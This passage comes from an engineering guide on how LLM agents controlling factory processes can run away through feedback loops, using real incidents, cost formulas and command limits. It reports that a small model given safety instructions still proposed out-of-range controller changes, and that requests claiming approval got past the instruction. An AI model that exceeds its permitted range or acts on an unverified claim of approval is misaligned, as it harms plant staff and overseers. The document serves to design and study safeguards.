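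In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme started on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

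While processing 212 parent orders from customers, the router on the eighth server sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each parent order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of stocks it had not meant to sell, and it lost over $460 million.

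A parent order is like a production order on the canning line, and the count of traded shares is like the count of recognised cans. The missing count existed in another part of Knight's system, which had registered that the orders were full but did not pass this on to the router. The surplus also showed up in an account for trades that the software could not match to an order. Senior staff saw the surplus growing when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly work out where these ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, as comparing the photocell with the inspection count would do on the canning line.

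Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, placed for trading before the open, had triggered the e-mails, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

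Staff made things worse when they first tried to repair the fault. They treated the most recent change as the cause and, while the router was still trading, removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. A plant could make a similar mistake by reloading an older inspection model that recognised even fewer of the new cans.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The account is still unusually reliable for an industrial failure, because investigators could compare the firm's code history, messages and trades. It is strong evidence that a lost completion count can cause a very large runaway, but we can't estimate from it how often an AI agent would lose one.

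### Starbucks's stock counts

A stock-counting app used in Starbucks cafés is a closer match to the unrecognised can. In September 2025 the company rolled out Automated Counting, made by the startup NomadGo, across North America. Staff held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app counted milks, syrups and other drink ingredients from camera and laser-scanner data. *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, Cunningham's January 2026 investigation for Reuters, cites ten café workers and managers who said that the app often confused similar milks or missed items. Starbucks withdrew the app on 18 May 2026.

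Changing products caused much of the difficulty. According to The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, the app was 99% accurate in controlled tests. But seasonal cups and limited-time packaging could require up to six weeks of retraining, and NomadGo's developers sometimes learned of a new item only when it was already on the shelves. In one café, the app counted five cartons of oat milk as ten because the camera caught a reflection in a steel fridge.

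The miscounts also affected deliveries, according to one employee. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington State, who said that when the app overcounted a product, the store was sent too little of it. The formula for the canning line gives the same result, because an inflated stock figure reduces the order.

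The two kinds of miscount affect orders differently. A reflection that doubles the count stops mattering when the shelf is empty, because doubling zero still gives zero. The café runs short, but the next count is right and the order returns to normal. An item the app never recognises counts as zero however many are in the storeroom, so deliveries can't correct the figure. That could lead to runaway ordering if the count alone set the order, but there is no public evidence that it did, and staff who could see a full storeroom were well placed to object.

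Photographs of cafés overstocked with food in September 2025 do not provide such evidence. Cunningham links the surplus to Starbucks having just scaled back a separate automated ordering programme, which predicted sales and, employees said, tended to recommend too little. The surplus items were sandwiches and pastries, which the counting app did not cover.

Starbucks said in January that the app had improved product availability, but gave no figure. When it withdrew the app, the company told Reuters it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted", as Cunningham reported in May. The case is therefore good evidence that new packaging can cause a widely used recognition system to fail, but weaker evidence of how the errors affected orders.

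### What language models add

An LLM agent can be part of either canning loop. It can also repeat itself for reasons unrelated to stock figures.

The most direct feedback loop is retrying after an apparent failure. Suppose an agent releases an order for 50,000 cans and the manufacturing execution system accepts it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and sends the order again. If the fault is in the confirmation, resending the order won't fix it, however many times the agent tries. Unless the receiving system can recognise duplicates, for example by a unique order number, each retry starts another production run.

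LLM agents usually work from a transcript. The software around the model adds each command and its result to the transcript, then prompts the model for the next command. A recorded error can make the model more likely to repeat the command that failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six small models. Each model had four commands to choose from, and the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure went into the transcript.

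Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, to separate the effect of the message from that of the command's text. The command's text accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy strings already in their context, and in these models that tendency outweighed the effect of the error message.

This explains why some obvious remedies failed. Telling the models not to repeat a failed command did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most likely output produces the same output from the same text. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

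The largest of the six models had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the effect was generally weaker in larger models of the same family. Gumaan warns against extending the trend to sizes that were not tested. Bigger models can still repeat themselves, though. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, counted how often agents made the same call with identical details at least twice while answering questions from databases and documents. These are the results for one set of questions that needed several searches:

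| Model | Planning one step at a time | Planning all steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.4% | 1.5% |

When Otani and colleagues made the search tool less reliable, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 66.9% of tasks if it planned one step at a time, and in 13.9% if it planned ahead and made a new plan only after a failure. They suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan prompts a model to reconsider its approach. The two models that repeated calls most were the newer reasoning models, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model will repeat itself less. Stronger models have come out since, and anyone choosing one should run this test on it. The figures measure how often a model repeats a call, not how much harm that does. A repeated search does very little harm, but a repeated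 production order may do more.

An agent can also vary its commands while keeping a wrong explanation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in 55.3% of samples, one model reused a plan that had already failed. Another made the same call three or more times in a row in 12.4%. On the canning line, an agent might write "labelling machine misaligned" in its notes at nine o'clock. At ten it reads the note as an established fact, sees that the rejects have continued, and moves the labels further. The transcript is now part of the loop, because the agent is treating its original guess as evidence that the guess was right. The trace should therefore include the agent's notes, marked to show which entries are measurements and which are its own conclusions.

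Some loops are in the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 LLM agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. It confirmed 68 in 47 projects, including 17 retry loops and 14 conversations between agents with no cap on the number of turns. In 26 of the 68, whether the loop stopped depended on the model's output. One virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again, with no cap on the number of attempts.

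Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, and Hou and colleagues found these cases by reading code rather than by observing runaway behavior. They did not look for agents that keep working without making progress, which reading code can't reveal. Their most useful point for a factory is that a limit on an inner loop does not cover an outer one. In the reordering example, the agent might start afresh each hour, release one order and finish. It would never reach a cap of ten steps per session, because the repetition comes from the schedule that starts the sessions.

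### Agents that respond to each other

When several agents share a process, one agent's output becomes another's input. On the canning line, an inspection agent might report that only 5% of cans are usable. A planning agent that needs 100,000 good cans would then order 2,000,000, and a purchasing agent would buy the metal and labels to match. Both would have responded sensibly to what they received, and the purchasing agent's records might even seem to confirm that demand was high.

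Experiments with the beer game suggest how such errors grow. In this exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next one up, and deliveries take weeks. Small changes in what customers buy tend to become large swings in the factory's orders, which is called the bullwhip effect. Human players contribute to it by giving too little weight to goods they have ordered but not yet received. Earlier experiments found the same failing in LLM agents, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

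This is like leaving "stock on order" out of the reordering formula. If the canning agent did so and planned every ten minutes, it would place five orders before its first 42-minute run finished, for a total of 250,000 cans against a target of 50,000. The orders would then stop if the label was recognised, because the finished cans would appear in stock. An unrecognised label would make the loop endless, and a plant could have both faults.

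In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in the game to LLM agents. Their best set-up cut average costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But without further training or limits on their orders, the agents could behave very differently from one run to the next, even when customers bought the same amounts. These differences grew over time and from the retailer up to the factory. Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers did not remove the problem, which suggests that it came from how the agents made decisions and not just from random variation in their answers.

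A low average cost in a trial is weak evidence that a group of agents will never order far too much. Tracing each agent's loop separately is not enough, because the planning agent may be acting on the inspection agent's mistake. The engineer has to trace the input back through every agent to a measurement that none of them produces, such as the photocell reading at the filler or a count of pallets in the warehouse.

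## Estimating what a runaway would cost

If a feedback loop can run away, engineers can estimate the loss before anyone installs the agent:

loss = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop) + fixed costs

The rate of damage is the money lost per minute while the runaway continues. Time to notice is how long the damage goes on before a person or device detects a problem. Time to decide is how long it takes to work out what is happening and get permission to act, and time to stop is how long the equipment takes to halt. Fixed costs, such as sorting the stock and restarting the line, don't depend on how long the runaway lasts.

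### The loss on the canning line

The invented canning line fills 1,200 cans a minute. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each surplus can costs 15 cents in materials and energy and 5 cents to empty and scrap, and replaces a can that would have earned 5 cents of profit. The damage is then 25 cents a can, or $300 a minute. Fixed costs are $10,000.

In the first of the two loops, the agent has an order for 100,000 cans but runs the line until the inspection system has recognised that many. The damage starts after 83 minutes, when the line has filled the order and carries on. If nobody notices until the end of the shift, about 400 minutes later, and it then takes 20 minutes to decide and 2 to stop, the loss is:

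$300 × (400 + 20 + 2) + $10,000 = $136,600

The time taken to notice the runaway accounts for $120,000 of the estimated cost. Halving that time would save $60,000, compared with $3,000 for halving the time to decide and $300 for halving the time to stop.

| How the plant notices | Minutes after the order should have ended | Surplus cans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count at the end of the shift | 400 | 506,400 | $136,600 |
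| Hourly count of pallets | 60 at worst | 98,400 | $34,600 |
| Alarm when the filler's count passes the order size | 1 | 27,600 | $16,900 |
| Alarm when the filler's count and the inspection count diverge | Before the order ends | 0 | $10,000 at most |

The last alarm would sound within ten minutes of the start of the run, which leaves more than an hour to act before the line makes its first surplus can. If the plant relies on the alarm for the order size instead, deciding what to do takes 20 of the 23 minutes, so the plant should shorten that step next. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause.

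In the second loop, the agent orders another 50,000 cans in each planning cycle, so the loss depends on the number of cycles. Each surplus order costs $12,500. If the agent plans once a day, a weekly stock count would catch it after six surplus orders, which cost $75,000. An agent that plans every hour, day and night, could place 167 surplus orders before the count and waste about $2.1 million if the materials lasted. A plant that lets an agent plan more often therefore needs to check its stock more often.

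Quality engineers have long weighed the cost of checking a process against the cost of detecting a problem late. *Joint Economically Optimal Design of X̄ and R Control Charts* does this for charts that track the average and spread of samples from a process. The model adds up the costs of sampling, of investigating and correcting the process, and of defective units, then searches for the sample size, sampling interval and control limits that minimize the total.

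A simpler version works for the canning line. Suppose each check costs *c*, the line runs *H* hours a year, and runaways start λ times a year and cost *r* an hour. Checking every *h* hours costs cH/h a year. Runaways start halfway between checks on average, so the damage before anyone notices costs λrh/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

h = √(2cH / λr)

If a check costs $10, the line runs 6,000 hours a year, a runaway happens once every two years and each hour of it costs $18,000, the best interval between checks is about 3.7 hours. The frequency of runaways is a guess, but the formula takes its square root, so the interval would only halve if runaways were four times as common. An automatic comparison of two counts costs almost nothing to repeat, so it can run all the time.

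### Losses that jump

Surplus cans pile up at a steady rate. Other losses stay small until the process crosses a threshold.

| Kind of cost | How it grows | Where it can jump |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and disposal | With each item made | When the warehouse is full |
| Lost capacity | With each minute, if the line had other work | When a late delivery triggers a contract penalty |
| Damaged equipment | With wear | When a part breaks or a vessel overheats |
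| Injury | With the time people are exposed | At the first accident, which may take only one machine cycle |
| Environmental release | With the volume released | When a tank overflows |
| Recall | With the number of items shipped | When the first unsafe item leaves the plant |
| Liability | With the number of people or businesses harmed | When someone outside the company is harmed |

Suppose a pump adds 5 cubic metres a minute to a tank with room for 200. For the first 40 minutes, a runaway costs little more than the electricity. Then the tank overflows, and if it holds petrol, the vapour may explode, as it did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

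Engineers call this deadline the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act, and adds that the safety system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions. If the tank could have room for only 50 cubic metres when the pump starts, the worst case leaves 10 minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the pump.

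The deadline is harder to see in a reactor that produces its own heat. The reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, and past a certain point it gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, so turning off the heater no longer helps. That point is the deadline, and it may come well before the vessel fails.

For these losses, the average response time can be misleading. The formula needs another term, the cost of the jump multiplied by the chance that the response takes longer than the deadline. Suppose a filling tank will overflow after 40 minutes, which would cost $10 million. If the response takes 15 minutes on average but more than 40 minutes one time in 50, the extra term is $200,000 per runaway, even though the average response would prevent the overflow. If missing the deadline could kill someone, the plant should set a maximum tolerable frequency for that event instead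 of weighing it against production costs.

### TSMC's contaminated wafers

There seem to be no published costs for runaways caused by AI agents in factories, so the most useful figures come from conventional production. In January 2019 the chipmaker TSMC discovered that it had been processing wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) with a contaminated batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The case had no known connection with AI, but the damage built up much as it would in a runaway, because production continued until the wafers' yield became abnormal.

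AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* cites press reports that put the number of scrapped wafers at between 10,000 and 30,000, but TSMC has never confirmed either figure. In a February statement, TSMC (2019) said it expected the incident to reduce its first-quarter revenue by about $550 million.

The headline figure is a poor measure of the loss, because TSMC expected to make up the scrapped wafers in the second quarter and earn about $550 million from them then. TSMC's annual report put the loss at NT$3.4 billion, roughly $110 million at the time, or a fifth of the headline figure. An estimate of a runaway's cost should include lost sales only if customers will not wait for replacements.

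The same report gives a loss of NT$2.6 billion from a computer virus that disrupted production in August 2018, although TSMC recovered all the affected equipment within three days. Even a short disruption can be very expensive when production is this valuable. After the photoresist incident, TSMC strengthened its inspection of wafers during production and tightened control of incoming materials. Both changes should help it notice a similar fault sooner.

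### What an hour of downtime costs

Figures for downtime are much easier to find, but most come from companies that sell ways to avoid it. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) puts the cost of downtime at $36,000 an hour for large makers of everyday consumer goods and $2.3 million an hour for large car plants. Siemens uses the report to advertise its predictive maintenance software. The figures come from 181 online interviews conducted between 2019 and 2023, an average of about 45 for each of the four sectors.

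The Swiss company ABB, which sells motors, drives and upgrades for them, commissioned a survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers for *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*. In Thompson-Richards's (2026) breakdown of the answers, 47% put the cost of downtime between $10,000 and $99,999 an hour, 29% between $100,000 and $499,999, and 7% above $500,000. These answers vary too much to be of much help in estimating the cost at any one plant.

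Estimates can also vary with the respondent's job. In a survey of 200 industrial leaders by Copia Automation (2025), which sells software for managing industrial code, senior executives estimated the cost of an hour of downtime at $4.29 million on average, and managers at $2.84 million. Another common figure, $260,000 an hour, comes from a 2016 study of business IT infrastructure, not factory lines, according to Reliamag's *The Real Cost of Unplanned Downtime in Manufacturing (2026 Data)*.

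These figures measure the cost of a stopped line, but a line usually keeps running during a runaway, so they are mainly useful for estimating what a safeguard costs when it stops production unnecessarily. If a safeguard holds 50 harmless changes a year and each hold stops the canning line for ten minutes, the line loses 500 minutes. At a profit of 5 cents a can, that is $30,000 a year, so the holds pay for themselves if they prevent one $136,600 runaway every four and a half years. At Siemens' $36,000 an hour, the same holds would cost $300,000 a year and would have to prevent more than two such runaways a year.

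The choice of figure could therefore determine whether a plant installs the safeguard. Siemens counts both the revenue from goods the line should have made and the wages of staff who can't work. This can count the wages twice, because the revenue would have paid for them. A plant should use its own lost profit, add any extra costs such as overtime or contract penalties, and leave out production it can make up later.

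### Accepting what should have been stopped

A plant can reduce false rejects by loosening its inspection, but it will then accept more bad product. At the end of September 2026, a Utah beverage company was recalling 77,760 cans of 7UP Tropical labelled "Zero Sugar", some of which contained the full-sugar version (Miller, 2026, *Recall of popular soft drink hits 77,000 cans after zero-sugar labels found*). The company presumably had to recall the rest because nobody could tell from the outside which cans were mislabelled.

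The invented canning line would fill that many cans in 65 minutes. The cost of the recall is not public. If it cost $1 per can to collect, refund and destroy the cans, the recall would cost about $78,000, not counting notices and staff time. At 25 cents per surplus can, the canning line would have to make about 311,000 surplus cans to lose as much.

The same mistake happened at least twice in 2025. Food Safety News' *Dr. Pepper Zero Sugar recalled for containing full-sugar version* (2025) reports a recall of 19,203 cases, and Sherratt (2025) reports a recall of 23,448 cans of 7UP. US regulators put both recalls in Class II, meaning that any harm to health is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is unlikely.

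None of the three recalls has a known link to AI, but an AI inspection system could easily make the same error. The labels were familiar, so a camera that checked only their appearance would have passed every can. To catch the mismatch, the plant would have needed to measure the sugar in the drink or check that the cans and the drink belonged to the same production order.

### Who pays

The manufacturer will usually bear most of the loss from a runaway that only makes surplus goods. General liability insurance covers other people's claims for injury or damage, so it wouldn't pay for a warehouse full of unwanted cans. Property insurance generally requires physical loss or damage, and the cans are undamaged. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that property or cyber insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, but an insurer could argue that there was no interruption because the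 line kept running, even though it was making the wrong thing.

The manufacturer may also owe penalties on orders that the surplus production delayed. According to Siemens, a company that pays such a penalty adds it to the one it charges its own suppliers, so the firms at the bottom of the supply chain pay the most.

The contract determines whether the agent's supplier pays, and it may cap the supplier's liability. If the cap were one year's fees of $40,000, the supplier would cover less than a third of the $136,600 loss. A company can also end up recording a loss that began with someone else's mistake, as TSMC did when it included the loss from a supplier's faulty photoresist in its own cost of revenue.

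Insurance matters more when a runaway injures someone or when defective goods reach customers. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that many policies used to cover losses involving AI simply because they did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Since 2025 insurers have introduced exclusions for AI. Some of the most important come from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers.

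| Exclusion | Type of insurance | Claims it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI by anyone |

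The ISO forms took effect in January 2026 and are optional. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether an anomaly detector that produces only a score does. Big I contrasts generative AI with ordinary AI that processes data and makes decisions, but an insurer might argue that a score is a response.

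Berkley's exclusion is harder to dispute. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes wording that applies to AI used "by any person or entity", so the exclusion could affect coverage for an engineering firm sued over an agent it installed, or for directors sued by shareholders after a large loss.

Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, said that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret AI exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Insurers were seeking regulators' approval to use the ISO forms, but nobody knew how many would adopt them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Before putting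 an agent on a line, a manufacturer should therefore ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers injury or damage caused by the agent's commands.

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Big I describes a policy from the specialist Testudo that covers injury, property damage and other people's financial losses caused by generative AI. Testudo does not insure vendors that adapt a general model into a specific product, so a manufacturer should check whether the firm that built its agent has other insurance.

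Insurers have little evidence for setting premiums. Lyons notes that there is little loss history for modelling events such as a badly calibrated vision system passing an entire defective run, which could lead to thousands of identical claims. Court records don't provide this evidence either, because most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, according to McMullin. The story of the holiday cans doesn't include a cost. A manufacturer can estimate the cost of one runaway from its own prices, line speed and response times, but there is no reliable public figure for how often runaways happen.

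## Limiting what the agent can command

A command limit works even when nobody foresaw the mistake, because it restricts what the plant will carry out regardless of the agent's reasoning. Engineers can therefore calculate the worst possible result before the agent starts.

### The limits in order

Suppose an agent is allowed to adjust the setpoint of a heater that normally holds 72 degrees. The control software carries out a command only if it passes all the checks below. The settings are invented.

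| Limit | Setting for the heater | A command it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted variables | The heater setpoint and nothing else | Speed up the conveyor |
| Allowed range | 70 to 75 degrees | Set 80 degrees |
| Step size | 1 degree per command | Go straight from 72 to 74 |
| Rate | 2 degrees of movement an hour | A third 1-degree change within the hour |
| Waiting time | 20 minutes between changes | Another change after five minutes |
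| Cumulative total | 4 degrees of movement a shift | A fifth degree, up or down |
| Expiry | Permission ends after four hours | Anything later, until someone renews it |

With only the step limit, an agent that sent a command every minute could raise the setpoint by 60 degrees in an hour. The rate limit cuts that to 16 degrees over an eight-hour shift, and the allowed range stops it at 75. The plant still needs a cumulative limit, because an agent could wear out the steam valve by moving the setpoint up and down all day within the range. Production orders have no natural range. A hundred orders for 50,000 cans each would all pass a limit on order size, so the plant also has to limit the number of orders or their total size.

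The waiting time between changes depends on how long a change takes to show. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let AI agents adjust a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The chamber's temperature has a time constant of about three hours, so 63% of a change appears in that time, but only about 5% appears in the first ten minutes. An agent that checked every ten minutes and saw almost no response could make 18 changes before most of the first one showed.

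Joo and Kim's software also blocks a command if a person has recently changed something in the plant. This keeps the agent from undoing an operator's correction. After accepting a command, the software reads the new value back from the controller. It logs every command, including those it blocked.

Letting the agent's permission expire protects a plant when nobody is watching. Someone or something other than the agent has to renew the permission, because a runaway agent could keep renewing its own. Engineers also have to decide what the plant does when permission ends. Joo and Kim gave each run a time budget and restored the original setpoint afterwards. On other equipment, holding the last value may be safer.

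### Why instructions are not enough

An engineer could write the same limits into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow them. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested a small language model, Mistral 7B, that translated operators' requests into changes for a controller. The model always had the list of variables and their allowed ranges. It proposed changes for 30 of 35 out-of-range requests when it had no safety instruction, and still did so for seven of the 35 when instructed to refuse unsafe or out-of-range actions.

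The instruction was less effective against requests to bypass a protection, reducing the number of proposals from 83 to 66 out of 87. It had no effect on ten requests that included a claim of approval. A larger model would probably follow the instruction more often, but control software that compares the requested value with the allowed range will always refuse all 35 out-of-range requests.

The control software must also keep its own counters, because many agents start each session with a new transcript, and a total stored there would reset to zero. The agent's login should not allow it to reach the controller by any other route or change the limits.

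### Limits for the canning line

In the first loop on the hypothetical canning line, the agent would make 2,000,000 cans to fill an order for 100,000, because the inspection system recognises only 5% of them.

One suitable limit stops the line when the photocell at the filler has counted 105% of the order. For an order of 100,000 cans, a line running at 1,200 cans a minute reaches that limit after 105,000 / 1,200 = 87.5 minutes, with 5,000 excess cans. If it then takes two minutes to halt, it makes another 2,400. At 25 cents a can plus $10,000 in fixed costs, the loss is $11,850, compared with $136,600 if nobody notices until the end of the shift.

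Another limit stops the line when the inspection system rejects 50 of any 1,000 consecutive cans. If the system rejects 95% of cans, the line stops after about 53 cans, or less than three seconds of production. Since 1,000 cans pass in 50 seconds, the line stops within a minute whenever the system rejects at least 5% of cans.

A tighter limit stops a runaway sooner but may also stop a healthy line. On an ordinary day, the inspection system rejects 1,037 of every 100,000 cans, counting both sound and defective ones. If the rejects are independent of each other and the line runs 6,000 hours a year, different settings would give these results:

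| Limit | Chance stops on a healthy line |
|---|---|
| 101% of the order | About nine orders in ten |
| 102% or 105% of the order | Practically never |
| 20 rejects in any 1,000 cans | Nearly two an hour |
| 30 rejects in any 1,000 cans | Two or three a year |
| 50 rejects in any 1,000 cans | Practically never |

The 101% cap is too low because the line normally needs to make about 101,050 cans to get 100,000 that pass inspection. A 102% cap would work on these figures, but 105% leaves room for extra scrap when the line starts up. Percentage caps work less well for small orders. On a trial order for 100 cans, six rejects would be enough to reach the 105% cap, and that would happen by chance about once in a thousand orders.

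The reject limit would also stop the line for a harmless change, such as a new label, if the change pushed rejects above 5%. The 105% cap is less sensitive because it acts only if the inspection system rejects more than 4.8% of the whole run.

The plant should use both limits because they rely on different measurements. If the inspection system loses its connection, the reject count never reaches 50, but the photocell still counts cans.

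The 105% cap doesn't stop the second loop, where the agent keeps ordering another 50,000 cans and each order finishes normally. Stopping that loop requires a limit across orders. For example, the software could refuse any order that would bring the number of filled but unshipped cans above 75,000. It would accept the first order but, if nothing had shipped, refuse the second, which would bring the total to 100,000.

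This limit would eventually stop a line that is working normally, because rejected cans never ship and so gradually use up the spare 25,000. At the normal reject rate, that takes about 33 hours of running. Subtracting the inspection system's reject count would solve this, but the limit would then not stop a runaway, because the count would include all the unrecognised cans. A fixed allowance for scrap, such as 2% of the cans filled, avoids both problems.

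### Small corrections that add up: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show why limiting each command is not enough. Both involved conventional flight software, with no AI. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

These aircraft had a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS limited each command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, at a speed of 0.27 degrees a second.

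MCAS had no effective limit on how many times it could repeat a command. It reset when the pilots moved the stabilizer with their electric trim switches and then released the switches. If the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. A full command took just over nine seconds, so two could move the stabilizer by 5 degrees in less than 25 seconds, minus whatever the pilots had corrected in between.

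On both flights, a single faulty sensor activated MCAS. Moving the stabilizer could not correct the faulty reading, so the reading could trigger another command. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position. After several commands, the stabilizer was so far out of position that the pilots could not compensate with the control column alone.

The pilots' corrections reset the software, and a plant can easily have the same weakness. On the canning line, if an operator cancels a surplus order, the figure for stock on order falls and the agent's formula orders the cans again.

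Boeing's revised MCAS software permits one activation each time the measured angle rises past the threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below that threshold. The total nose-down movement cannot exceed one full command, however often the pilots interrupt it. MCAS also stops moving the stabilizer at a limit that leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone. It compares the two angle sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A monitor that works across both flight computers can shut down erroneous stabilizer commands. The FAA (2020) required the new software when it allowed the aircraft to return to service.

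The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had dealt with the same fault by switching off the stabilizer motor. The FAA nevertheless required a design in which safety does not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure. The most useful lesson for a plant is that an agent's cumulative allowance should reset only when an independent measurement shows that the original condition has gone, never because someone interrupted the agent.

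### Command validators and Simplex

Fixed limits apply regardless of what the machine is doing. A conveyor speed of 100 rpm may be safe with a guard closed and dangerous with it open. A command validator also checks the machine's state, so it can allow that speed when the guard is closed and reject it when the guard is open.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds of validator. A rule-based validator checks things like whether a named valve exists and whether the machine can move from its current state to the requested one. It takes almost no time and catches every violation of the rules engineers have written, but it can't predict how the process will respond. For example, it might accept a temperature target that the plant can't reach because the cooling valve is already fully open.

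A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the command there and calculates what would happen next. It would catch the unreachable temperature, but it takes longer and depends on an accurate model.

When either kind rejects a proposal, the agent can try again, up to a fixed number of attempts, before an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial recommends telling the agent which limit it broke and by how much. It also suggests counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all attempts, which would help stop an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

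A validator's approval can quickly go out of date. If someone opens a guard after the check but before the machine moves, the command is no longer safe. Taukoor and colleagues therefore say a plant must prevent such changes from invalidating a decision, and must keep the controller's own interlocks.

The Simplex design backs up a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted decision module that lets the complex controller run only while the module can still keep the system safe or hand control to the verified fallback. A version called Black-Box Simplex works with controllers whose internals nobody can inspect, so it suits learned models.

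The switch to the trusted controller has to happen before the process reaches the danger point. Suppose an agent controls a pump that adds 5 cubic metres a minute to a tank. The trusted controller needs two minutes to stop the pump, during which 10 cubic metres flow in. If the decision module checks the level once a minute, another 5 can enter between checks, so the switch must happen while the tank still has room for at least 15 cubic metres. In a 200-cubic-metre tank, the agent can't use 7.5% of the volume, but its mistakes can't cause an overflow as long as the level gauge and the trusted controller work.

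Simplex needs a safe region that engineers can define and a fallback that can keep the process inside it. These are fairly easy to provide for a tank level but much harder for product quality, where staff may not know that anything is wrong until they test the product.

### Three guarded systems from 2026

Joo and Kim's tests at an air-drying plant provide some of the best evidence on command limits, because the agents controlled real equipment. In 14 live runs, Joo and Kim asked agents to bring either the chamber temperature or the dew point (a measure of how dry the air is) into a target band. The agents could change only one setpoint in each run. They knew the goal but had to learn from refused commands which setpoint they could change and what the limits were.

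The agents sent 61 commands to the safety software, which rejected 25. Fifteen of the rejected commands specified a setpoint that the run did not permit, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents still reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

Some of the refused commands would have done no harm. Eleven of the 15 forbidden commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The cumulative limit was also tight for the task. Joo and Kim had asked for the chamber to be warmed by 0.6 degrees, but the limit allowed the agents to raise the supply air by only 3 degrees, which would warm the chamber by about half a degree. The refusals show that the limits worked as intended, but not how many accidents the limits prevented.

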